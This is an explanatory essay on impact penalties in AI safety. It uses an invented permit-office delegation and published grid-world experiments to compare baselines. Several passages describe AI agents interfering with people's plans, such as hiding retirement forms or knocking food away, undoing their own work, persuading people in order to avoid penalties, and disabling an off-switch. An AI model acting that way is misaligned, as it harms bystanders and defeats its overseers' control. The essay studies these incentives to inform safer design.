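# Why Impact Penalties Rarely Count the Human Roles an AI Was Asked to Take Over

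## What an impact penalty is, and an example of a delegated job

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward, in proportion to how far the agent has moved the world from some reference state. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent receives a number (the reward) after each action and learns to act in whatever way collects the most reward over time. The reward is the agent's only information about what its designers want, so the agent doesn't consider anything they left out of it when choosing between two ways of doing the job.

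*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because that is quicker than going round. The designers can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could ruin many other things in the room (the paper mentions the walls and an electrical socket), and nobody can list them all beforehand. The designers wanted something like "move the box, subject to common sense", but common sense is hard to write down. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments for faults of this sort, notes that someone who asks a robot to move a box also expects it not to scratch the furniture or bump into people, usually without saying so.

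Making the agent more competent does not prevent side effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, restrict the term "side effect" to effects that would still occur if an oracle handed the agent the best possible policy for its reward. On that definition, the robot that breaks the vase is doing what its reward favours. With a very capable system, the gap between the written goal and the intended one can become extreme. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that shutting down the entire internet would satisfy the goal of filtering the spam in one person's account. Designers could add safety clauses to the goal one at a time, but they would need more of them as the system became more powerful.

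Lindner and colleagues divide an agent's true reward into two parts. The first covers the task, and designers usually get it roughly right because the task is why they built the agent. The second, the missing part, covers how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever the task, and it would have to include everything that ought to stay as it is. An impact penalty is a substitute for this second part. People have already arranged most places to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to be bad than good. A designer who cannot say which changes are bad can still discourage large ones.

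An impact penalty is a crude shortcut, as its proponents admit. Armstrong and Levinstein say that people want low *negative* impact, not low impact in general, but can't define the negative impacts in advance. Amodei and colleagues note that if everyone likes a side effect, there is no reason to avoid it. Both points matter when a machine takes over work a person used to do, since the people involved may well disagree about whether they like the change.

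### The formula, the vase and the omelette

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward that the agent receives at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, sₜ₊₁ is the resulting state, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline, the reference state for the same moment. The deviation measure d turns the difference between these two states into a number, and the weight β sets how much that number counts against the task reward. Other papers use other letters (Armstrong and Levinstein write the weight as μ, Lindner and colleagues as λ), but nearly all proposals fit this form. A designer can choose the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight separately.

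Krakovna and colleagues use two examples to explain why one might subtract a penalty for damage instead of forbidding it. In one, an agent has to get from A to B as fast as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, the agent has to make an omelette. Both agents will by default do something irreversible, since neither a broken vase nor a broken egg can be repaired. A hard rule such as "never make the starting state unreachable" would save the vase, but it would also rule out the omelette, however much someone wanted one.

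A penalty can deter an agent from breaking the vase without deterring it from breaking eggs for the omelette. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that reaching B earns 50 points, the detour round the vase loses 2 points for the extra time, and an irreversible breakage loses 10. The agent ends up with 40 points if it smashes the vase and 48 if it walks round it, so it walks round. Now suppose that the omelette also earns 50 points and that breaking the eggs loses the same 10. The agent gets 40 points for cooking and none for leaving the eggs alone, so it cooks.

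The broken vase is a side effect, a change the agent causes that its objective does not call for. The broken eggs are a task effect, a change that is part of the objective. The designer makes this distinction, but the formula has no term for it. The penalty is the same for the eggs as for the vase, and the agent breaks the eggs only because the omelette's reward exceeds the penalty. It would not make an omelette worth 8 points.

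This is easy to miss, because the outcome looks the same as if the penalty didn't count the eggs. Amodei and colleagues were fairly explicit that they wanted an agent to prefer the less disruptive way of reaching its goal, or to work within a limited "budget" of impact, rather than to have no impact at all. Necessary breakages count against that budget too.

The changes an agent is penalized for depend on the baseline, and researchers have mainly used three. All but the simplest require a definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define it by assuming a special action, the "noop", that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

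- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent was deployed.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing at its last step only.

None of these definitions mentions the task. A designer can compute all three without knowing what the agent is for.

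### When the principal asks for the replacement

The examples so far concern objects. The case is harder when a person's job changes and someone with the authority to request that change has done so.

The principal is the person or body that gives the agent its task and may change it. In a *requested delegation*, the principal explicitly asks the agent to take over a role that a person performs. *Displacement* is that person's loss of their part in the role, or of the ability or standing to resume it. A person can lose some of these and keep others. A clerk on two weeks' leave gives up only their part in the role, while a clerk who has not decided a case for a year may still have the title and the desk but no longer be able to do the work.

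Some researchers look to the objectives of individual agents for protection against a slow loss of human influence, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call gradual disempowerment in *Position*. This raised the question of whether an impact penalty can register the displacement of people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses the counterfactual comparison from side-effect penalties to measure what an assistant takes away from a bystander. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective based on human power itself. If low-impact design is to help prevent the loss of human influence, it has to work in the plainest case, where the person in charge wants a human replaced and says so.

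Handovers appear in the older literature on penalties, but mostly in passing. Lindner and colleagues mention an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. They worry that the car would crash if the agent then did nothing, which makes doing nothing a poor standard of safety. The example leaves out what happens to the driver's ability to drive.

Displacement on request also fits awkwardly with the vase and the omelette. The person stopping work is clearly like the broken egg, because the principal asked for it and an AI can't take over a job while its holder goes on doing all of it. The person's loss of the ability to do the work is harder to classify. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, and gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that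 ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The owner didn't ask for that, and a principal who hands a job to an AI doesn't ask for the former holder to forget how to do it. But the forgetting, unlike the smearing, results from the agent doing exactly what the principal requested, over a long enough period. It could be called a side effect because the request doesn't mention it, or a task effect because the request can't be carried out in full without it. Both descriptions seem defensible to some degree, and the formula can't distinguish between them because it contains only a reward, a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight.

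### The permit office

We can use a small worked example to follow the displacement through each of those parts. The office and its numbers are invented.

A clerk decides permit applications. The director of the office, who is the principal, asks an AI agent to take over this job for 12 months. At the start of each month, the agent either decides that month's applications, for a task reward of 1, or does nothing, for a reward of 0. If the agent does nothing, the clerk decides the applications if still able to. After three consecutive months without deciding any, the clerk's competence lapses, and it does not return by itself.

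| The agent's choice | Clerk's state | Task reward | Who decides the applications | Effect on the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | Competent | 1 | The agent | One more month without practice; the third in a row brings the lapse |
| Does nothing | Competent | 0 | The clerk | The count of idle months goes back to zero |
| Decides | Lapsed | 1 | The agent | None; the competence stays lost |
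| Does nothing | Lapsed | 0 | Nobody | None; the competence stays lost |

An agent that decides every month collects 12 points of task reward over the year, but the clerk's competence is gone by the end of the third month. The agent could avoid this, somewhat as it could go around the vase, by letting the clerk decide one month in three to stay in practice. It would forgo a point for each of those months, and it would also be doing less than the director asked for, which is one reason to doubt that the clerk's lost competence is the same kind of side effect as a broken vase.

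In this example, the deviation measure uses four equally weighted options, which are things that may or may not still be possible in the office. The deviation is the share of these options that are open in the baseline but closed in the current state. If the agent opens an option that was closed in the baseline, the deviation does not change. The measure is modeled on relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachable states in much the same way. Attainable utility, a closely related measure, does so for a set of goals. One of the four options is "the clerk can decide applications alone". The other three, which might include "applicants can file on paper", stay open whatever the agent does, so they never add to the deviation.

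When the clerk's competence lapses, one of the four options is gone, so the deviation is 0.25 in every month in which the lapse counts. An agent that decides the applications receives 1 − 0.25β in those months and 1 in the others. The lapse counts only if the clerk can still decide alone in the baseline that the penalty compares with the present, and only if the deviation measure lists that ability. The example assumes the second condition by listing the ability explicitly, but a designer with no particular interest in clerks might not have thought to include it.

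The example is simplified, mostly in ways that make the lapse easier to see. The clerk's competence vanishes on a known date, whereas real skills fade gradually and at different rates. A real office would have colleagues, manuals and perhaps a training budget. The director's request is also unusually simple, covering a single role for a fixed term. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the director is the user, whom the assistant serves, and the clerk is roughly the bystander, whom the assistant affects but whose position its objective leaves out. The clerk works for the director, though, while their bystander has no such relationship with the user.

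The example also has only one agent and one job, which probably makes displacement look less harmful than it is when many jobs are handed over. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a series of low-impact AIs might together have a large impact even if no single one did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, describes a similar problem with handovers. Each can look reasonable and stay well controlled while together they gradually disempower people. The framework adds that losses such as dignity at work register only weakly when a company assesses its own risks. The penalties of many agents can add up to protection only if each penalty counts some of the loss. In the permit office, that loss would be the clerk's lapse, at 0.25 times β a month. Where, if anywhere, does it appear in the agent's reward?

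## Comparing with the start, or with an AI that never acted

The starting-state and inaction baselines both branch off at deployment, so the clerk's lapse reduces the agent's reward every month it lasts.

Under the starting-state baseline, the option of the clerk deciding applications alone stays open all year, because it was open on the first day. It is also open in the real office in months 1 and 2, so the agent receives no penalty. The option closes in the clerk's third idle month, leaving the real office with one option fewer than the baseline. The agent then receives a penalty of 0.25β in each of the ten months from month 3 to month 12, for a total of 2.5β against a task reward of 12.

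The inaction baseline gives the same figure. It requires a forecast of the year without the agent's decisions, in which the clerk would keep deciding, stay in practice and still be competent in month 12. In many of the toy problems that researchers use, very little happens when the agent does nothing, but in a delegation a person does the work, so the baseline includes the role that the director asked the agent to take over.

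Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) state in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that their baseline represents what happens by default, whatever the agent's goal, and they don't claim that the default is safe. The director's request rewards the agent for deciding applications but changes neither baseline. The agent receives the same penalty for a lapse that follows from its instructions as it would for locking the clerk out of the office by mistake.

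With these baselines, the formula also subtracts the deviation again at every step until the gap closes, whereas the sums for the vase and the omelette counted each breakage once. If the director had asked for 24 months, the clerk would still lose the same competence on the same date, but the agent's total penalty would be 5.5β.

### If the clerk was going to retire anyway

The two baselines give different answers when something in the office changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose the clerk already planned to retire in month 6. Retirement closes the option "the clerk can decide applications alone" whether or not the agent acts.

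Under the inaction baseline, the agent is now penalized only for months 3 to 5, a total of 0.75β. From month 6, the forecast without the agent also has no clerk, so the real office matches the baseline. This seems fair, because the clerk had five months of work left and the agent took away three of them.

Under the starting-state baseline, the agent's penalty is still 2.5β, because there was a competent clerk on the first day of the year. An agent that never decided an application would also be penalized, from month 6 to month 12, for a retirement it had nothing to do with, and its penalty would be 1.75β.

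| What happens in the office | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides every month | 2.5β | 2.5β |
| The agent decides every month; the clerk was due to retire in month 6 | 2.5β | 0.75β |
| The agent never acts; the clerk retires in month 6 | 1.75β | 0 |

Penalizing an agent for other people's decisions gives it a reason to prevent those decisions. If the agent can also handle staff paperwork, it can avoid a penalty of 1.75β by losing the retirement forms. Researchers call this interference. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues test for it formally by removing the task reward, keeping only the term meant to prevent side effects, and checking whether the baseline's own course of action is still the best one available. If some other policy scores higher, there is an incentive to interfere. In the retirement case, doing nothing scores −1.75β and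 doing nothing except blocking the retirement scores 0, so the starting-state baseline fails the test. The inaction baseline passes because an agent that does nothing always matches a forecast in which it does nothing, so its penalty is zero, and no policy can have a lower penalty.

The incentive to block the retirement is strongest for an agent that has kept the clerk in practice. An agent that decides every application gains nothing by blocking it, because the clerk's competence is gone by month 6 anyway. An agent that let the clerk decide applications one month in three would have incurred no penalty up to that point, but would then incur the full 1.75β unless the clerk stayed on.

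Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, distinguish the two baselines by what each assumes about the world. The starting-state baseline makes sense if people had already arranged things well when the agent arrived, and the inaction baseline makes sense if the processes already under way, including other people's plans, were leading to good outcomes. The first assumption is hard to maintain for long because, under it, even the movement of a clock's hands is a departure from the proper state of things. Naiff and Goel (2023), in their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, drop the starting-state baseline because they think nobody would want that much stagnation in the real world.

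A worked example in the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues shows how much the measured deviation can depend on the baseline, even when the agent's conduct and the resulting room are the same. The room has two vases and so four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, or both broken. The agent has broken one vase. Compared with a baseline in which both are intact, it has put two of the four states out of reach, and the deviation is 1/2. Compared with a baseline in which only the other vase is broken, it has put one state out of reach, and the deviation is 1/4.

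The inaction baseline has a similar difficulty with people who respond to the agent. Suppose the clerk hears about the AI and resigns in the first month, but would have stayed in the forecast without the agent. The agent's penalty then starts two months earlier than before, and it could avoid 0.5β of that penalty by persuading the clerk to stay until month 3. An agent penalized for people's reactions has a reason to manage them. But exempting reactions is also risky. In the discussion under the forum post *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, one contributor warned that an agent that isn't penalized for human reactions has an incentive to manipulate people into producing its effects for it. The clerk's lapse is partly a human reaction, because the agent decides the applications but the clerk does the forgetting. If a designer exempted all human reactions, the lapse would probably be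 one of the first effects to drop out of the penalty.

### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested these incentives in a 2018 paper, revised in 2019, using small grid worlds in which a simple learning agent moves one square at a time. They combined each of the three baselines, including the stepwise one, with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility and a cruder one called unreachability, which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state.

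The researchers also varied whether the measures were discounted and whether they counted only losses or any change, including gains. A discounted measure treats a state as slightly less reachable the more steps it takes to get there, while an undiscounted one counts only whether the agent can get there.

The agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000. A performance score hidden from the agent recorded whether it behaved as the designers wanted, with 1 for the best behaviour and 0 for the behaviour they were trying to prevent. For each combination, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best score, averaged over 20 runs. This favours the penalties, because a real designer has no hidden score for choosing the weight. It also makes the failures more convincing, since a score of 0 means that none of the eight weights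 helped.

In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square by either of two equally long routes, one of which knocks the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route and mostly left the dish alone. Adding a penalty with the starting-state baseline, using either relative reachability or attainable utility, lowered the score to 0. The dish was uneaten in the starting state, so the agent is penalized if the person eats it, and it can avoid the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt.

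Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passed this test, but only because the agent can never return to the starting state. It gets the maximum penalty whatever it does, so it gains nothing by saving the dish. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a plainer summary of the experiments, describes this as avoiding interference "arguably, for the wrong reason". All the penalties with the inaction or stepwise baseline scored close to 1.

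The Vase environment has a similar belt, but it carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. It is meant to move the vase and then leave it alone, and an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline, many of the penalties brought the score down to 0, because the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its 50 points and then put the vase back to break.

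| Baseline | Sushi: did the agent take the dish? | Vase: did the agent put the vase back? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes, with relative reachability and attainable utility; no, with unreachability | No |
| Inaction | No | Yes, with discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability, and with every measure that counts gains as well as losses; sometimes, with discounted attainable utility that counts only losses; no, with undiscounted unreachability or with undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses |
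| Stepwise inaction | No | No |

Undiscounted measures avoided the problem because the agent could always put the vase back on the belt. If it can still reach every state, it has lost nothing by their standard, so it gets no penalty and has nothing to undo. The permit office's measure counts the clerk's option as closed for as long as the clerk is out of practice. Under undiscounted reachability, oddly, the lapse would stop counting as soon as the agent could arrange a retraining course, even if nobody ever took it.

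Turner and colleagues found the same two faults in other grid worlds, with attainable utility measured over randomly generated goals. Their agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person when the baseline was the starting state, and it rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt when the baseline was inaction. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues returned to the sushi belt with a different method, which rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Without a baseline, the agent took the dish in every episode. With an inaction baseline that ran from the start of the episode, it never did. When a small neural network approximated the calculation, the baseline was less reliable, reducing interference from 0.64 times an episode to 0.05.

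These experiments are small and old, and they used a perfect model or close approximations of what would happen if the agent did nothing. They are good evidence about incentives, because the agents found the undesired behaviour by themselves and the arithmetic explains why, but they don't show how often a modern system would do such things in an office. The person at the sushi belt is a customer, and nobody in either environment has a job that the agent takes over.

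### Why designers wanted the agent to stop paying

The agent puts the vase back because it is rewarded only once, when the vase leaves the belt, but is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation until the episode ends. Putting the vase back stops the penalty, and the agent keeps its 50 points. Researchers call this offsetting. Turner and colleagues describe the fault as penalizing a single action many times over. In their example, a robot earns a reward for rescuing items that someone has thrown away by mistake. It might save a vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away.

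Lindner and colleagues trace the fault to how people write rewards. Designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase being off the belt. They usually want the task done for some further consequence, such as still having a vase next week, but nobody can assign a reward to every consequence. The unrewarded consequences still count as deviations from the baseline, so an agent that has already collected its reward has a reason to undo what the task was meant to achieve.

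In the permit office the agent earns a point every month, so it would lose future points by giving up the job. But suppose the director rewards it for clearing a fixed pile of applications, and it finishes the pile in month 8 and can earn nothing more. If it keeps the job, it receives a penalty of 0.25β in each of months 9 to 12. If it retrains the clerk and hands the work back in month 9, the office matches the inaction baseline again and the penalties stop. Its total penalty for the year is then 1.5β instead of 2.5β.

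If the agent earned a point every month, it would lose 4 points by handing the work back for the rest of the year, so it would gain overall only if β were above 4. An agent that plans well and has a weight that large would be unlikely to have let the clerk lapse in the first place. So this kind of hand-back is most likely when the reward comes early, or when someone adds the penalty after the takeover. Naiff and Goel mention the second possibility, that an agent may have made a large change before it had any low-impact requirement.

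The director asked for an AI to run the permits for a year, so would probably regard the hand-back as a malfunction. For the clerk, it is the only event that year that restores both the skill and the role. Designers saw offsetting as a fault and tried to remove it, mainly by adopting the stepwise baseline. When an AI has been given someone's job, this removes its incentive to give the job back.

The starting-state baseline gives the agent the same incentive here, even though every penalty with that baseline passed the Vase test. The agent's task in that test was to keep something as it was at the start, whereas the permit agent's task is to change something, so going back to the start undoes the task.

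A designer might try to keep the part of offsetting that helps the clerk and drop the rest. Krakovna and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that offsetting can be useful. They describe an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall, so it should undo its action by closing the door. This is one of their reasons for going back to a baseline that runs from the start. Lindner and colleagues propose a way to separate desirable offsetting from undesirable offsetting. They think the agent should be free to undo a step that was only a means to the task, like opening the door, but not something that follows from completing the task, like the vase staying whole. They suggest drawing a causal graph of the agent and its surroundings, and barring the agent from undoing whatever lies downstream of the goal.

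The clerk's lapse follows from the agent deciding the applications, which is the goal itself, so that test would bar the agent from reversing the lapse, just as it would bar reversing the results the director wanted. Yet the director asked only for the agent to make the decisions, and has no obvious reason to object if the clerk takes a course. Retraining the clerk doesn't require handing back the work, which is what would defeat the request. But a retrained clerk with no applications to decide forgets again within three months, so the agent would have to arrange a course every quarter.

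Late hand-backs can also do worse than annoy the director. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent may do serious harm by reversing a change it made long ago, because other people have since made decisions that depend on the change. By month 9 the clerk may have taken another post, and the director may have given up the lease on the clerk's office. Naiff and Goel think that undoing short-lived effects is often fine and that the danger grows with time. This is awkward for human roles, because the agent can return the work most safely in the first weeks, when the clerk has lost very little and the agent has not yet incurred any penalty.

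### The AI that nobody switched on

The inaction baseline in these experiments assumes that the agent is present but does nothing. In the original proposal, Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare the world with one in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. To make that world possible, they imagine sending the AI's start signal along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI has a low impact if the world given X is not too different from the world given ¬X. The comparison still works when X is almost certain, because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely the condition is.

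They also compare probabilities, whereas the grid-world experiments compare one state with another. Suppose the clerk has an even chance of retiring in month 6. The agent's penalty is 0.75β if a single forecast has the clerk retiring and 2.5β if it has the clerk staying. Weighting the missing option by the chance that the clerk would still have been there gives 1.625β. Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities for a more general reason. In environments where small disturbances grow, any single forecast will soon differ from what actually happens, whatever the agent does.

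An AI that does nothing can still have effects, because people respond to its presence. Lindner and colleagues note this when explaining why the later definition departs from Armstrong and Levinstein's. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can see whether it is running, which would leave its decisions as the only visible difference between the two worlds. That can't work for an AI whose takeover of the permits is public.

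The choice of baseline can determine whether the penalty counts the clerk's lapse. Suppose the director moves the clerk to the archive on the day the AI arrives, before it has decided anything. In the baseline with an idle AI, the clerk is also in the archive, decides nothing for three months and loses the same competence at the same time. The baseline therefore matches the real office, and the agent's penalty is zero all year. In the baseline where nobody switched the AI on, the clerk never moved, and the agent's penalty is 2.5β.

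So the inaction baseline contains the human role only if the human is still available to do the work. The worked example assumes this, since its rules say that the clerk decides whenever the agent doesn't. But when an agent takes over a car from a human driver, the driver has let go of the wheel, so a forecast in which the agent does nothing has nobody driving. Real delegations probably fall somewhere between the two. If no permits came out for a month, the director would presumably call the clerk back from the archive, and a good forecast would include that.

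The baseline in which nobody switched the AI on has a weakness, which Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote. If the signal fails, people will probably try again. For a general worry about powerful AI this is a technical nuisance, and they point to methods that might stop the AI from taking further attempts into account. It matters much more in a delegation, because the director has decided to replace the clerk and a failed signal won't change that. Suppose a second attempt succeeds a month later. The clerk then loses competence at the end of month 4 in the baseline and at the end of month 3 in the real office, so the agent is penalized for only one month, 0.25β. The more determined the director is to hand the job to an AI, the more closely the baseline resembles the real office.

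## Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step

The stepwise inaction baseline branches off much later than the other two. In the permit office's month 8 baseline, the agent decides applications for seven months and then pauses for the eighth. The baseline includes everything the agent did before the current month, so the penalty covers only the difference this month's action makes.

Turner and colleagues introduced this baseline to prevent offsetting, and they gave two reasons for it. The agent is penalized for an effect only once, at the step that causes it, and an agent that does nothing always has a penalty of zero. Krakovna and colleagues add that the penalty then falls at the same step as the reward, so the agent has nothing to gain by undoing its work afterwards. The baseline became the usual choice. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*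 (2025), which presents a method for training agents to consider others, still uses it for the same two reasons.

Turner and colleagues also link the baseline to the assumption that people and processes keep adjusting helpfully to whatever the agent has done. In the office, that would mean the director and the applicants have adapted well to an AI that decides permits. They may well have, but one way to adapt is to stop employing a clerk who can do the job.

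| Month | Real office | Office if the agent had paused that month | Penalty with the stepwise baseline | Penalty with the starting-state or inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clerk competent, one idle month | Clerk competent, no idle months | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Clerk competent, two idle months | Clerk competent, no idle months | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Clerk lapsed | Clerk competent, no idle months | 0.25β | 0.25β |
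| 4 to 12 | Clerk lapsed | Clerk lapsed, nobody decides | 0 | 0.25β each month |
| Whole year | | | 0.25β | 2.5β |

The agent's penalty for the year is 0.25β, a tenth of the earlier figure. It would be the same if the director had asked for 24 months or ten years. The agent has no reason to delay the lapse. If it let the clerk decide in month 3, the lapse would come in month 6, which would reduce its penalty by 0.75β with either of the earlier baselines. With the stepwise baseline, the agent would give up a point of task reward and still incur the same 0.25β three months later.

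Oddly, the guarantee of no penalty for doing nothing also covers an agent that abandons its role. Suppose the agent stops deciding applications in month 9. The clerk can't take over, so nobody issues permits, but the agent's penalty is zero because the baseline is also an office in which the agent paused. With the inaction baseline, the agent would at least keep losing 0.25β a month for having left the office in that condition.

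### Getting the clerk back

Suppose instead that the agent keeps the job and arranges a course for the clerk in month 9. With the earlier baselines, a successful course would reduce the agent's penalty by 0.25β in every month that the clerk stayed competent. With the stepwise baseline, it doesn't reduce the penalty, because if the agent had paused in month 9, there would have been no course and the clerk would still be out of practice. The course opens an option that is closed in the baseline, and the office's deviation measure counts only losses. The agent may even end up with a larger penalty, because the clerk would lapse again by month 12 for lack of practice, and this second lapse would add another 0.25β. Once the clerk has lapsed, the agent therefore does best to leave the clerk out of practice.

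Some measures count gains as well as losses, and these penalize the course itself by 0.25β. Turner and colleagues chose to count gains because an agent that expects someone to switch it off can become better able to pursue almost any goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues found the same thing in the 2019 revision of their stepwise paper, using an environment from Turner and colleagues in which the agent can disable an off-switch before reaching its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, and left it alone when the measure also counted gains.

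Krakovna and colleagues note that counting gains can also discourage an agent from making changes people would like. Retraining the clerk is probably one such change. A designer who wants the agent to accept being switched off may therefore choose a measure that penalizes giving a person a skill as much as taking it away.

### Forecasting what happens if the agent stops

An effect often occurs some time after the action that causes it. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at that step. By the time it breaks, the moving vase is already part of the baseline, so the agent never receives a penalty for the breakage. To catch such effects, designers add *inaction rollouts*, which are forecasts of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. They compare a forecast from the current state with one from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in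 the forecast that starts with it on the belt, so the agent receives the penalty when it puts the vase there.

A comparison without forecasts can miss nearly all of an action's effect. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. They measure its ability to collect 1 point for every step it stays on, with each later point discounted by a further factor of γ. That ability is worth 1/(1 − γ) if the agent disables the switch now and γ/(1 − γ) if it waits one step, because it could still disable the switch at the next. The difference is 1 whatever γ is. In their experiments γ was 0.996, which makes staying on worth 250, so the comparison includes only 1/250 of that value. A version of their agent that worked without forecasts failed the off-switch test for this reason.

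Krakovna and colleagues combine a whole forecast into one number. For each option, they take

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s) + γV(s¹) + γ²V(s²) + …]

In the permit office, V would be 1 if the option is open and 0 if it is closed, and s¹, s², … are the forecast states after one month, two months and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so RV is an average over the future. The deviation is the loss in RV, averaged over the four options.

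In month 1, the agent decides the applications and the clerk is idle. The forecast from there assumes that the agent then stops, so the clerk decides the applications in month 2, the count of idle months returns to zero, and the clerk stays competent from then on. The clerk is also competent in the baseline forecast, so the deviation is zero. In month 2, the clerk has been idle for two months, but the forecast again assumes that the agent stops before the clerk lapses, and the deviation is again zero. In month 3, the clerk lapses. The option is now closed in every month of the agent's forecast and open in every month of the baseline forecast. This is a difference of 1 on one of four options, so the penalty is 0.25β. From month 4, the clerk has lapsed in both forecasts, so the deviation is zero and the total penalty for the year is the same as without rollouts.

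The forecast leaves out the loss that comes from continuing, because it assumes that the agent will stop. Each month of the takeover is harmless if it is the last one. An agent that plans three months ahead will still know about the penalty in month 3, so the lack of an earlier warning matters less than the penalty's size. That penalty is small because averaging counts a permanent loss as 0.25 however long it lasts. If a designer instead added up the missing months to the end of the year, the penalty in month 3 would be 2.5β, as much as with the earlier baselines. Neither version does this, since Krakovna and colleagues average, and Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single later moment.

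Rollouts matter when the agent's steps are short. If each step lasts a month, the clerk has time to notice that the agent has paused and do the work. But a real system acts many times a day, and nobody calls the clerk back from other duties because the software was idle for an hour. Suppose the agent acts daily, the clerk's competence lapses after 90 idle days, and the office needs a week to bring the clerk back. Without rollouts, the penalty for the lapse is zero, because the clerk would not have been at the desk on day 90 even if the agent had paused that day. With rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty on day 83, the last day on which stopping would still have saved the clerk's competence. In this case, rollouts preserve the 0.25β penalty but don't increase it.

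Lindner and colleagues have a general objection to inaction rollouts, which forecast that the agent takes its current action and then does nothing, even if it has just jumped and needs to land. They suggest forecasting with the agent's own policy instead, while keeping inaction for the baseline. This would work better for the permit office. In month 1, the forecast would have the agent deciding applications all year and the clerk's competence lapsed by the end, while the baseline would have a competent clerk. If the designer compares the two forecasts at the end of the year, the agent incurs 0.25β in each of months 1, 2 and 3, or 0.75β in total. That is three times as much, and it starts while the clerk can still recover. But it also counts one lapse three times, the kind of repeated counting that Turner and colleagues wanted to end, and the penalty is still zero from month 4.

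### The door and the red light

Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of the stepwise paper, later argued against its baseline. Her forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, published under the username Vika (2020), gives two examples of effects that a task requires the agent to set in motion. In one, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shops and may let strangers into the house by leaving it open. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues uses the same example, with wind and a vase instead of strangers.

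The forecast from the open door ends with a broken vase, since an agent that does nothing doesn't close doors. If the penalty for a broken vase is 10 points, the agent loses them when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the baseline includes the open door and the vase that will break because of it. Closing the door would save the vase, but it would take an extra step and wouldn't give the agent its 10 points back, so the agent leaves the door open.

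The other example in Vika's post involves a pedestrian. An agent has to drive along a straight road from A to B. Once it accelerates, the car keeps its speed, so doing nothing carries it forward. Further along, the light is red and someone is crossing. When the agent accelerates, the forecast is that the car will hit the pedestrian, and the agent receives the penalty for that immediately. By the time it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent incurs no further penalty for driving on and would probably incur one for braking, which departs from that default. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with that of a car that never set off, which gives the agent a reason to stop.

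A stronger penalty for hitting people would not fix this, because the agent would already have incurred it, whatever its size, while it still had time to prevent the accident. In the comments, Armstrong took the example as a sign that the penalty has to account for meaning, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon that flies off the road is not. Vika replied that the deviation measure should handle that difference, and that her example was about something else.

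The clerk's lapse follows the same pattern. The agent incurs 0.25β in month 3 and after that has no reason to do anything about the clerk. The pattern is milder in the office because the agent incurs the penalty when the lapse happens, not before. The resemblance would be closer if the designer used the forecasts that Lindner and colleagues prefer. An agent that had planned to continue all year would then have incurred 0.5β by the end of month 2, while the clerk was still competent, and changing its plan would not reduce that penalty.

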